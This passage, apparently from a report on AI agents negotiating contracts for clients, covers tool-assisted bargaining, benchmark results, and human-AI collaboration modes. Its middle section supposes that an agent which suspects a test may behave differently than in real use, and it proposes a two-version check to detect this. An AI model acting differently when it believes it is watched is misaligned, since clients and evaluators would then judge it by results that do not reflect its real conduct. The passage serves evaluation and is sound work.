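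Tools could make a client's agent considerably better than the ones in simulations. In the trading game, Qian and colleagues also tested a purpose-built program that estimated the other players' values from the offers they accepted and declined, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. It captured 74 to 80 percent of the possible joint gain, more than people or either model. The models did not improve substantially when asked to write several proposals and choose among them. A language model that could call such a program might combine its calculations with the ability to explain an offer. However, the program had a big advantage because it was given the range of possible values and the exact rules. In a drug contract, someone would first have to estimate what the supplier could accept. Fixed message formats improved the deals in Albayaydh and Zhao's experiments and are easier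 to adopt, provided the other side agrees to use them.

**Suspicion of a test** could make an agent behave differently in a simulation than in real use. The construction game is presented as a game with points, and ProMediate's prompt for thoughts calls the negotiation "realistic", which could signal that it is simulated. A model that recognizes an exercise might concede more easily because the concession has no real consequences, or follow its limits more carefully because it expects to be checked. Neither benchmark tests for this. A client could do so by running the same contract talks in two versions, one presented as an exercise and the other in the format of its live purchasing system, with real-looking documents and no mention of scores. If the agent accepts different prices in the two versions, its results in the exercise are a poor guide to how it will negotiate for the client.

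Clients can also do part of the negotiating themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) gave 243 people in three-person bargaining games three kinds of AI help: an adviser that recommends moves, a coach that comments on the player's own ideas, and a delegate that acts alone. Talks between agents resemble only the games played by delegates. With an adviser or a coach, the result also depends on whether the client takes the advice, so a hospital that wants to keep its own negotiator would have to test the negotiator and the AI together.
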